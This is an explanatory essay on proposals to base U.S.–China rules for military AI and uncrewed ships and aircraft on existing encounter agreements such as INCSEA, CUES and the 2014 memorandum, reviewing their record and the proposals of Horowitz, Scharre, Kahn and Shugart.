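# Proposals to Model U.S.–China Military AI Rules on Air and Sea Encounter Agreements

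## Existing rules for military encounters at sea and in the air

An encounter agreement sets out how the military ships and aircraft of different states behave and communicate when they meet. The best known is the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after several years of their ships bumping each other and their aircraft making threatening passes. The United States and China have built up a looser set of arrangements since 1998. Since 2021, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and elsewhere have proposed these agreements as the model for U.S.–China rules on military AI. Such rules would set out agreed behaviour, signals and consultation for ships and aircraft steered by software. The existing agreements are written almost entirely for ships and aircraft with crews aboard, and even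 for those their record is mixed.

### Confidence-building measures

Encounter agreements are one sort of confidence-building measure (CBM): a step such as notification, consultation or a rule of behaviour that states take to make unintended conflict less likely, without giving up weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), count unilateral steps as well as agreements, so a government can adopt a CBM without waiting for anyone else to sign. They follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting the measures into four kinds:

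- Information-sharing and communication. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- Inspection and observers, such as the observation flights that states made over each other's territory under the Open Skies Treaty.
- Rules of the road for military operations. INCSEA belongs mainly here.
- Limits on the readiness or operations of forces, for example a cap on troops near a disputed border.

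Under an arms control agreement, by contrast, a state promises not to develop, build, field or use certain weapons. A CBM does not restrict a state's arsenal. INCSEA, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out, had no direct effect on the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. That makes CBMs easier to sign, but it also means that a state determined to start a fight keeps the weapons to do so.

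### Four agreements

Four texts are relevant to the U.S.–China case. INCSEA, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) and a 2014 U.S.–China memorandum set rules of behaviour. The fourth, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), sets up a forum for talks but has no such rules.

| | INCSEA (1972) | MMCA (1998) | CUES (2014) | 2014 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Soviet Union, now Russia | U.S. and Chinese defence ministries | Pacific navies, including the U.S. and Chinese | U.S. and Chinese defence ministries |
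| Legal force | Binding | Binding, but only as to holding talks | Voluntary | Non-binding |
| Rules of behaviour | Ships and aircraft | None | Ships and naval aircraft | Ships; air-to-air from 2015 |
| Complaints | Naval attachés, then an annual review | Either side can raise them at the talks | Left to the states concerned | MMCA talks |

Beneath all of them lie the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which apply to warships as well as merchant ships.

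The United States proposed talks with the Soviet Union in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The negotiation took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, lists what they agreed. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations. A ship that shadows foreign vessels must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and may not endanger or "embarrass" them (hamper their movements). Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes in mock attack, launch objects towards the other side's ships or illuminate their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over those ships. Captains signal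 their intentions with the ordinary international codes, and each government broadcasts a warning three to five days before any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. The text sets no minimum distance. The negotiators left that question to a joint committee, whose first meeting led to a 1973 protocol against mock attacks on non-military ships.

A navy with a complaint documents the incident, reports it to the other navy through a naval attaché and raises it at the annual review. This procedure faced a hard test in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the landing ship USS *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The naval historian Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April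 and reported two more incidents by the 26th. The head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as breached, and that the review existed to deal with such incidents. The delegation went but declined the lavish outings that usually came with the trip.

Discretion helped the reviews. The U.S. Naval Institute describes a stamp in the Navy's headquarters that marked papers for American and Soviet eyes only. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. Both sides made concessions. In 1983 remarks quoted by Winkler, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that U.S. pilots had changed how they joined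 up on Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

China and the United States have no agreement quite like this. The MMCA dates from January 1998, and FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* gives its full title as an agreement "on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety". It is a formal international agreement, and *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea* (Pedrozo, 2012) cites it from the U.S. government's treaty series. But it mainly commits the two militaries to meet and discuss safety, as they were still doing in 2026, and contains no rule on how close pilots may fly.

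For years neither side was eager to go further. Pedrozo records that a U.S. Chief of Naval Operations, asked about negotiating an INCSEA with China, replied, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." He meant the COLREGs. China had long objected that an encounters agreement would imply a relationship as adversarial as the one between Washington and Moscow, according to a press report that U.S. Pacific Command relayed.

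The first shared rules were multilateral. In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of 21 navies, met in Qingdao and adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) by what the U.S. Pacific Fleet called an overwhelming majority. The wording is soft. The English text, reproduced with a Japanese translation in the blog post *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), lists actions "the prudent commander might generally avoid", including aiming weapons or fire-control radar at another ship and shining lights into a bridge or cockpit. Captains should keep a safe distance, which they judge for themselves from the visibility, the traffic, how both ships handle, the crew's level of training and their understanding of the other captain's intentions.

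The most practical part of CUES is the radio plan. Ships call each other on VHF channel 16 and call aircraft on 121.5 or 243 MHz, in English, using a short vocabulary of standard signals. Commanders choose whether to give their position and intentions. The symposium does not arbitrate disputes. CUES includes drones in its definition of naval aircraft, but its definition of naval ships does not mention uncrewed vessels, a gap that a later proposal is meant to close.

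Seven months later, the two defence ministries signed their own memorandum. The National Interest's *MOUs* traces the American push for it to a close encounter between a Chinese fighter and a U.S. P-8 patrol aircraft. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites the COLREGs, the MMCA and CUES as common ground. The following September, the ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft in a supplement to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). Aircrews should keep a secure distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", a phrase highlighted in The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

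The memorandum's qualifications matter more than its rules of courtesy. It is non-binding, and *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (The Diplomat, 2015) pointed out that crews follow the air rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive off a surveillance aircraft could read that as permission to disregard the rules. Still, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) officer Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, welcomed the memorandum as the first CBM the two militaries had concluded. That count excludes the MMCA, which is a forum without rules.

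### The record

American officials and naval historians broadly agree that INCSEA reduced the number of incidents. Lehman said in 1985, according to FAS, that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop over the agreement's first decade. Hard numbers are scarce. Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters, according to a review in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, but that total cannot show a decline because it does not separate encounters before 1972 from those after. Counts also depend on crews filing reports, and the U.S. Navy warned in 2022 that its personnel were underreporting incidents with Russian forces.

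Some of the decline may be due more to the détente of the early 1970s than to the agreement. But the procedure kept working when relations were bad. After a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner KAL 007 in September 1983, Soviet ships tried to interfere with the American and Japanese recovery operation. An American admiral called it "a very severe challenge to the agreement", and the United States protested through the channel INCSEA had created, according to the Naval Historical Foundation.

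INCSEA's clearest failure came in February 1988, when two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were claiming innocent passage, the right to sail through another state's territorial waters, but Moscow denied that they had that right there. The collisions arose from this legal dispute rather than a misread signal, and rules of seamanship do not settle where ships may sail. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* acknowledges that INCSEA did not stop incidents altogether but says it made them rarer and less severe, which seems about right.

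It is much harder to tell whether INCSEA prevented escalation than whether it reduced incidents. A National Defense University study does not separate the two, crediting the agreement with "reducing the potential for an incident to occur or escalate". It is reasonable to infer that fewer collisions meant fewer chances for a crisis, but the superpowers had not gone to war over a naval incident before 1972 either. Tom Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), observes that few major wars have begun with a close encounter between ships or aircraft. Because such wars are so rare, their absence after 1972 is very weak evidence that the agreement prevented escalation.

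Shugart also distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with a mishap or malfunction. His example is the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when false radar returns helped persuade the Americans that North Vietnamese boats were attacking. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that escalates a conflict further than the actor expected, as when Germany marched through Belgium in 1914 and brought Britain into the war. INCSEA addresses accidental escalation by requiring ships to keep clear of each other, and inadvertent escalation by banning mock attacks, which the other side might mistake for real ones.

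The U.S.–China agreements have a weaker record. In April 2001, three years after the MMCA, a Chinese F-8 fighter and a U.S. Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days after their emergency landing. The MMCA had no rules for how the pilots should conduct the encounter. Such rules existed by 2018, but that September a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea, according to the U.S. Navy. A ship moving at 12 knots covers that distance in about seven seconds. In June 2023, another Chinese warship cut across the bow of the USS *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait at 150 yards. In the CNAS report, Shugart cites the 2018 and 2023 encounters as breaches of the COLREGs that the 2014 memorandum should have ruled out.

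The National Defense University study interprets Chinese harassment of American surveillance missions as a way of raising their cost and risk until Washington changes its behaviour. If so, the danger is intentional and unlikely to stem from ignorance of the rules, so a code against carelessness can do little to prevent it. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon told MarineLink in 2015 that the rules could avert only accidents caused by reckless or overassertive captains. The two governments also disagree about which encounters are violations. American officials call some intercepts unsafe and unprofessional, while China considers them professional and appropriate, according to Eurasia Review.

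Experience on land suggests that such measures may still limit violence when they fail to prevent a clash. India and China have several agreements to keep the peace on their disputed Himalayan border, including limits on military build-ups. These did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, the worst of which killed 20 Indian soldiers, but the troops fought with fists and clubs. In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre think that norms against firearms, consistent with agreements of 1996 and 2005, probably lowered the death toll. India's foreign minister gave this view some support at the time when he said that the Indian soldiers had been carrying arms, but that long-standing practice under those agreements was not to use them in a face-off. The closest parallel at sea is perhaps the 1988 Black Sea incident, in which the ships collided but nobody fired.

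That restraint can weaken. Shugart reports that both armies now regularly violate the border agreements, that some Indians consider them almost meaningless, and that breaking one provision tends to reduce respect for the rest.

### Uncrewed and autonomous systems

In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and then struck an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. A crew on the ground was flying it remotely. INCSEA was still in force between the two countries, and according to CNAS's 2024 report, CBMs would probably not have prevented the incident.

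An uncrewed system is a ship, submarine or aircraft with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or software does. An autonomous system is one whose software chooses some of its actions without a human deciding each one. The categories overlap but are not the same. A fully crewed destroyer may carry Aegis, an air-defence system that Shugart counts as semi-autonomous, while a simple drone may do only what its pilot commands. Because autonomy depends mostly on software, the same aircraft can be remotely piloted one day and autonomous the next, and an observer on a ship could not easily tell which.

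During an encounter, the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft can hear a warning, reply and turn away as long as the radio link holds. Militaries add autonomy partly so that a vehicle can keep operating when the link fails, as Horowitz and Scharre explain in CNAS's 2021 report, and at that point nobody can answer a warning or recall the vehicle. Under CUES, the commanding officer judges what distance is safe and whether to state his intentions, but on an autonomous vessel out of contact, programmers made those judgements before it left port.

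## Horowitz and Scharre's international autonomous incidents agreement

In a January 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for this kind of vessel, modelled on INCSEA. It was one of thirteen measures in the report, all of which they offered as "preliminary concepts" for others to examine, without advocating any of them. A few months earlier, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) had argued more generally in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that CBMs could be one model for managing the risks of military AI.

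### The risks

Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that military software can be brittle. A system trained on data can do well in a laboratory and then fail when conditions change, and militaries have little data on rare events or on how an adversary behaves in battle. In disputed waters, software can cause trouble even when it works as designed. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and set guidance aside when it no longer fits, but an autonomous system carries out its programming even if its commander would no longer want it to.

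Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That is out of date, since language models now routinely follow loosely worded instructions. It is less clear whether the software in a patrol drone would apply such instructions sensibly in a standoff its designers had not foreseen.

Autonomous systems may also react to each other in ways that neither side's programmers expected. The report's examples, both from commerce, are the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010 and simple pricing software that raised the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million on Amazon.

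Lost radio links could also prolong a war. If two governments agree a ceasefire, drones that nobody can reach may fight on for a while, and the other side may take that for bad faith. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that the problem is old. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after a treaty had ended the War of 1812, because news travelled slowly.

Autonomous weapons also make intent harder to judge. If an autonomous vessel fires on a warship, the warship's government has to work out whether the other side's leaders intended it, a local commander did, or nobody did. Governments already face the first two possibilities with human crews, and software adds the third.

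The evidence for these risks is mostly reasoning and analogy. The report cites several incidents involving drones, including China's seizure of a U.S. Navy underwater drone in 2016 and Iran's shooting down of an American Global Hawk in 2019. In both, people chose to act against an uncrewed vehicle, and faulty software was not the cause.

The war in Ukraine is closer to a test. According to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, the reported use of autonomous weapons there did not seem to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. But they add that autonomy has no agreed definition and that drone strikes often bring retaliation anyway, so a difference would be hard to detect. The behavior of two armies already at war is also little evidence of how two navies would react in peacetime. The risks are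 plausible, but the researcher Sisson, quoted in Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, finds no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is.

### The parts of the agreement

The agreement would apply mainly in the air and at sea. Suppose that an uncrewed Chinese patrol vessel is approaching a U.S. destroyer. Each part of the agreement would change something different for the destroyer's captain:

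- Rules of behaviour would tell him how the vessel should manoeuvre, and so which movements to treat as a warning sign.
- Notice of deployments in disputed areas would mean that he knew such vessels were operating there.
- Consultation between the two militaries would let American officers ask beforehand how the vessel behaves, or complain afterwards. In private, the authors expect, both sides would feel less pressure to save face. They concede that such talks are hardest to hold when they are most needed.
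- A hotline, which they mention as a possibility, would let the two sides talk while the incident was going on. The Chinese officer who answered could explain what the vessel was supposed to be doing. If its link had failed, he could not stop it.

Horowitz and Scharre do not propose specific rules, such as distances or signals, though they say how well an agreement worked would depend on those details. The agreement could be less formal than INCSEA and need not be legally binding, but they want it in writing so that each side knows what to expect. They acknowledge that U.S.–China incidents continued after the 1998 and 2014 agreements, but they see those agreements as something to build on.

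Two companion measures would help a captain know what he was facing. The first is to mark autonomous systems by their degree of autonomy, with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Militaries already use similar signals. A fighter pilot, for example, may tip a wing to show the missiles beneath it. Markings are less reliable than visible missiles because a navy can paint whatever it likes on a drone. They are credible only if navies have strong reasons to be truthful, and the report does not identify any.

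Honest markings could mislead too. Many systems switch between modes, so a single label may be wrong for part of a voyage. Even trained operators have misunderstood the automation they were using, as in the 2009 Air France crash the report cites. A foreign captain would know far less about the system than its operators. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal he trusted but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

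The other measure is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, waters that two states both claim, or another country's exclusive economic zone (the belt of sea, up to 200 nautical miles wide, where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources). This would be the easiest rule to check, since any drone inside the area would violate it, but it may also be the hardest to negotiate. Governments disagree about who owns the riskiest areas, and a state that withdraws its drones may seem to weaken its claim or its right to sail there. A ban covering economic zones would also restrict the United States much more than China, because American forces operate off China's coast far more than Chinese forces operate off America's.

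### Visible behaviour and hidden code

Nobody can tell from the outside what a drone's software will do, which is a major obstacle to any treaty that limits autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre argue that an encounter agreement largely avoids this problem because other countries can see how the drone behaves. They add that this depends on how governments write the rules. A captain can check whether a vessel stayed 500 yards away, but not whether a human was supervising it.

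If the patrol vessel crosses the destroyer's path and gives way correctly, the captain learns only that it obeyed the rule once. He does not know whether software or a remote operator made the turn, or whether the vessel would do the same at night, with its satellite navigation jammed, or after its next software update.

One correct manoeuvre is weak statistical evidence that a vessel is reliable. A vessel that failed 95% of the time would still get about one manoeuvre in twenty right. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the captain's navy would need to see about 300 correct manoeuvres in a row. This figure assumes that the encounters are similar and the software doesn't change, but a crisis is unlikely to resemble the routine encounters on record. Testers with much better access have a similar difficulty. Shoker and colleagues note that people who question an AI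 model directly, trying to make it misbehave, still see only part of what it can do.

The argument still holds, because an encounter agreement does not have to predict what the other side's software will do. INCSEA gave American officers grounds to complain about a single bad manoeuvre, without showing them Soviet captains' orders. Software could even allow a more thorough remedy than punishing one pilot, as a Soviet admiral could, because a navy that finds a fault in its code can correct every vessel that runs it, though all of those vessels share the fault until then.

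### Self-enforcing rules

Detecting a violation does not stop it, so Horowitz and Scharre would prefer self-enforcing rules, which a state harms itself by breaking. In their examples from the laws of war, an army that kills soldiers who try to surrender teaches the enemy to fight to the death, and if it fakes surrender, the enemy learns to ignore its real surrenders.

They also draw on maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century and developed mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries. It governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves, when he could use force or seize cargo, and his duties to a captured crew. Warships and privateers (private ships that fought for a government) were out of touch with home for long periods, much like a drone that has lost its communications link, so governments set the rules before the ships sailed. One weakness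 in the analogy is that a privateer captain, unlike a drone, could use his judgement when the rules did not fit.

Such rules can collapse, as they did for submarines. Prize law in the First World War required a submarine to surface, where its target or an escort could sink it, but submarines were highly effective when they stayed hidden and ignored the rules. Governments tried to regulate submarines in the early 20th century but did not adapt the rules to the new weapon, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. CNAS (2022) lists this and the bombing of cities among cases where states failed to achieve lasting restraint in war.

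Some rules for autonomous systems would create the same temptation. A surface drone gives up little by keeping clear of a destroyer or showing lights, but an underwater drone on a spying mission would defeat its purpose by announcing its presence. The rules most likely to last are therefore those that require states to give up little, and these may not cover the most provocative missions.

### The "shoot-second" declaration

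Even without an agreement, a government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires at them. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that the result could be stable if every country did the same and programmed its ships never to fire first. They compare such an announcement to saying which side of the road one will drive on.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, two autonomous ships, A and B, belong to rival navies. Each fires only if its sensors indicate an attack.

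As long as both ships correctly detect whether they are under attack, they can meet any number of times without a shot, because neither fires first. Someone who wanted a fight would have to order one, knowing that the other ship would shoot back.

Suppose that A's software mistakes a flare for a missile launch. A fires, in what its program treats as self-defence. B's sensors correctly detect incoming fire, so B fires too. A's sensors then detect a real attack, which seems to confirm the original misreading. Both ships have followed the rule, and each ship's log shows that the other fired first.

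Rare errors add up over many meetings. If each of the two ships has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a false alarm at each meeting, the chance of at least one exchange of fire over 1,000 meetings is about 18%.

Human crews make this mistake too, as American crews did in the Gulf of Tonkin. But when navies authorise a captain to fire in self-defence, a person still judges what is happening. Horowitz and Scharre warn in an endnote that handing the decision to a machine would create new dangers in a crisis, because the software is brittle and cannot judge context. A safer version of the rule would have an uncrewed ship wait for a human decision, or even take the first hit. With nobody aboard, waiting puts only the ship at risk. But an enemy who knew this could destroy the ship without facing return fire.

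The declaration also leaves open what counts as being fired on. Ramming, jamming and laser dazzling can all disable a drone without a shot. In 2023, Russian pilots brought down an American Reaper drone by dumping fuel on it and clipping its propeller.

### Later versions

In March 2021 a commission on AI appointed by Congress took up some of the report's ideas. Horowitz welcomed this at a panel discussion, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). He and Scharre had both been consultants to the commission, as they told the audience, so its support was not quite independent.

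The Reaper crash made the proposal topical, and three months later Kahn (2023) called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, a Foreign Affairs article. She focuses on what happens after an accident. Countries have no established procedure for an incident in which software made the decision, and she wants one that settles who is responsible and gives both sides a way to back down. She also thought the timing was right because the technology was mature enough for military use but its future form was still open to influence.

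The Reaper is an awkward example for an agreement on autonomous systems because it is remotely piloted. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian manoeuvres would have violated INCSEA if the aircraft had had a crew. INCSEA did not cover the incident because the aircraft was uncrewed, and rules for autonomous systems alone would not have covered it either.

CNAS widened the proposal's scope when it tested the idea at a workshop in Washington later in 2023. An attendee from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, explains in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that the draft covered all uncrewed systems, partly because a rival cannot tell from a distance which ones are autonomous. Many remotely piloted vehicles will probably also switch to autonomous operation when an enemy jams their communications.

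The participants then played out a crisis set in the South China Sea in 2030, with different groups assuming different CBMs were already in place. The attendee thought the exercise had exposed several weaknesses in the draft but did not name them. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. "Shoot-second" declarations and markings remained open questions.

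Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, published his latest, more modest version of the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). The paper mainly argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. It proposes the autonomous incidents agreement near the end, as one way to stop an accident from escalating.

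It is now mainly a forum where governments would share information about deployed systems that use machine learning. One benefit he sees is that it might help a government persuade its rival that an accident was unintentional, which is difficult when software is the cause. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a military is more believable when it blames an incident on a flaw it has already disclosed.

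Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and he now says that INCSEA reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". A forum is easier to agree on than a set of rules, but it is more like the MMCA than INCSEA, and the MMCA was in force when the two aircraft collided near Hainan. The agreement's new scope is also very wide. Horowitz expects AI to be part of nearly all military systems, so governments would have to choose which deployments to report.

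### Objections and replies

Someone at the 2021 panel asked how anyone could verify a promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions. Horowitz replied that unverified commitments can still be useful. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, which has probably made violations more likely, but he thinks the convention created a valuable norm. Kerstin Vignard, of the UN's disarmament research institute, said that verification methods were years away and that governments should not wait for them. These replies apply to some parts of the incidents agreement more than others, because other navies can observe how a drone moves but cannot tell whether a list of deployed drones is complete.

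Another worry is that by explaining how it tests its systems, a country may teach its rival to build more reliable weapons. Horowitz expects this to make Washington especially cautious about sharing with China. He would look for something like the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making the weapon more powerful. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the CNAS panel that the United States had given this technology to the Soviets because it made both sides safer. Horowitz admits that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

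CBMs are also easy to abandon. Shoker and colleagues, who favour them, note that a state can revoke a CBM in protest at a rival's behaviour and will join only if it sees the risks as the other parties do. But a state that upholds a CBM when relations are bad sends a reassuring signal. Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine.

China may not want to take part. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, disclosed that the Pentagon had twice tried to put military AI on the agenda with the Chinese military, which refused both times. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that any U.S.–China CBM on AI has to overcome the security dilemma, in which each side's preparations for defence look threatening to the other. That is difficult because CBMs are themselves meant to reduce this kind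 of mistrust.

American sceptics have the opposite concern, that Washington would keep its promises and Beijing would not. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler accept in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that China has a poor record, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argue that talks are also a way to deliver firm warnings. They add that the United States already has a policy on military AI and can promote responsible behaviour without limiting its own forces. This is a convincing case for talking, but it leaves open what Washington should do if China signs an incidents agreement and then breaks it. The best protection may be that CBMs are revocable, so the United States could stop sharing information and would still have all its weapons.

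## Shugart's plan to extend existing encounter rules to uncrewed systems

In his March 2024 report for CNAS, Tom Shugart, a retired U.S. Navy submarine commander, works out how the existing U.S.–China agreements, CUES and the COLREGs would need to change to cover uncrewed vehicles. He includes both remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, as well as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

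Shugart prefers confidence-building measures to a ban on autonomous weapons because he thinks militaries are bound to deploy such weapons at sea and in the air. Some loitering munitions, such as Israel's Harpy, already select their own targets. He would rather amend existing encounter rules than negotiate a new treaty because negotiations can use up trust as well as build it, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree only on the additions.

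### Gaps in the existing rules

The 2014 memorandum covers "military vessels", a term whose definition, according to Founders Pledge, rests on a paragraph of CUES and on Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 29, as quoted by CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, defines a warship as a ship that bears its country's markings, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed patrol boat fails the last condition on any ordinary reading. It may not even count as a ship, according to RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, because Article 94 requires ships to have crews.

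In War on the Rocks, Shugart says only that the memorandum "appears to exclude" uncrewed warships. He is right to be cautious, because the U.S. government interprets the law more broadly. As early as 2008, the Department of the Navy's *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* described four uncrewed boats as "vessels of the Navy". A U.S. handbook on naval law treats maritime drones as warships with sovereign immunity, which would protect them from boarding and seizure. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an article on the website of the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls this the "most egregious example" of Washington trying to make international law by itself.

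Beijing might therefore worry that agreeing to add uncrewed vessels to the memorandum would concede the American position on immunity. The two sides could perhaps avoid the dispute by stating that the safety rules apply to uncrewed vessels whatever their legal status.

CUES counts drones as naval aircraft but does not cover uncrewed vessels, and it provides no way to communicate with either. A captain who calls an unknown boat on channel 16 expects someone to hear the call and answer in English. A remotely piloted boat with the right radio could relay the call to its operator, but an autonomous boat that had lost its link would have to answer the call itself.

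The memorandum's list of actions commanders should avoid also assumes that vessels have crews. It includes shining lights at another vessel's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but the memorandum has no guidance against blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras and radar or jamming its control link. A Chinese crew could disable an American boat's collision-avoidance sensors without breaking any of these rules, which might cause a collision.

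Shugart finds the 2015 supplement ambiguous on how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions, and it barely addresses encounters between two uncrewed aircraft. The two countries introduced even the rules for crewed aircraft without practising them first. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted at the time that American and Chinese ships had practised CUES together several times but that the two sides had no plans to practise the air rules.

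The difficulty with the COLREGs is mostly compliance. Their definition of a vessel, which Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* quotes, covers "every description of water craft", though lawyers still debate how it applies to uncrewed ones. But the rules require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that remote piloting does not satisfy the rules, and that China and Iran use this to portray American uncrewed vessels as illegal and dangerous to mariners. In a 2008 notice, the U.S. Navy conceded that the four boats it covered could not fully comply. Shugart would amend the regulations on lights, sound signals and distress signals, and on the duties of a ship's master and a remote operator. It is currently unclear who counts as the master of an uncrewed boat that causes a collision.

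### The Black Sea collision and the seized underwater drone

INCSEA requires pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching the other side's aircraft. Flying across an aircraft's nose and dumping fuel on it plainly violates that rule, but the rule did not protect the American Reaper drone that a Russian fighter struck in March 2023, because INCSEA defines aircraft as "manned" military craft. Deleting "manned" would have extended the rule to the Reaper. An amendment like the one Shugart proposes for the U.S.–China agreements would also prohibit blinding a drone's navigation sensors, which might cover spraying fuel over a camera.

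Such a rule would have let American officials complain of a specific breach at the next INCSEA review instead of arguing about general standards of airmanship. It probably would not have saved the drone because, Shugart argues, nothing prevents a state from violating a CBM when it wants to, and the Russian government seems to have approved of what happened, since its defence minister nominated the pilots for state awards.

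China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December 2016 is a better test of the U.S.–China memorandum, then two years old. According to Schmitt and Goddard, the drone belonged to the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* and was about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. Washington called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China returned it about five days later.

Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. If the drone was a military vessel, China broke that rule. But the drone had no crew, and Schmitt and Goddard conclude in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) that it is unclear whether such devices are ships and unlikely that they are warships. The salvage clause therefore probably did not apply.

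An amendment would have removed that doubt, but China had another defence. Its defence ministry said a navy crew had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. The Pentagon said the *Bowditch* was close by and had radioed to ask for the drone back. To deal with this excuse, the amended clause would need to specify how a navy claims a drone as its own and how quickly the other side must then return it.

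### Declaration, amendment or new agreement

Shugart sets out three routes, each building on the one before. First, the United States would declare that its uncrewed vessels and aircraft will follow the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 supplement and CUES. Ideally, allies would make a matching declaration about CUES. He suggests Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Washington would reserve the right to suspend its declaration at any time.

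Shugart told Breaking Defense, in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, that the United States would give up little because it would probably program its vehicles to behave this way anyway. American drones would therefore behave much the same with or without the declaration, but a Chinese captain would know what to expect. Publishing the rules also makes the drones easier to exploit, since a captain who knows that an American boat will always give way can push it off course whenever he likes. Shugart acknowledges that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed system just to learn how it reacts, and that China might grow more suspicious if the United States moved first.

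The two militaries would next negotiate small amendments through the MMCA talks. These would extend the existing texts to uncrewed systems and include a promise by both sides to follow international guidance as far as practicable until better rules exist. The two sides can change the memorandum's annexes or add new ones by mutual consent, according to the supplement published by the USC US-China Institute (2015). They did so about ten months after the original announcement, adding the air-to-air rules and accompanying definitions.

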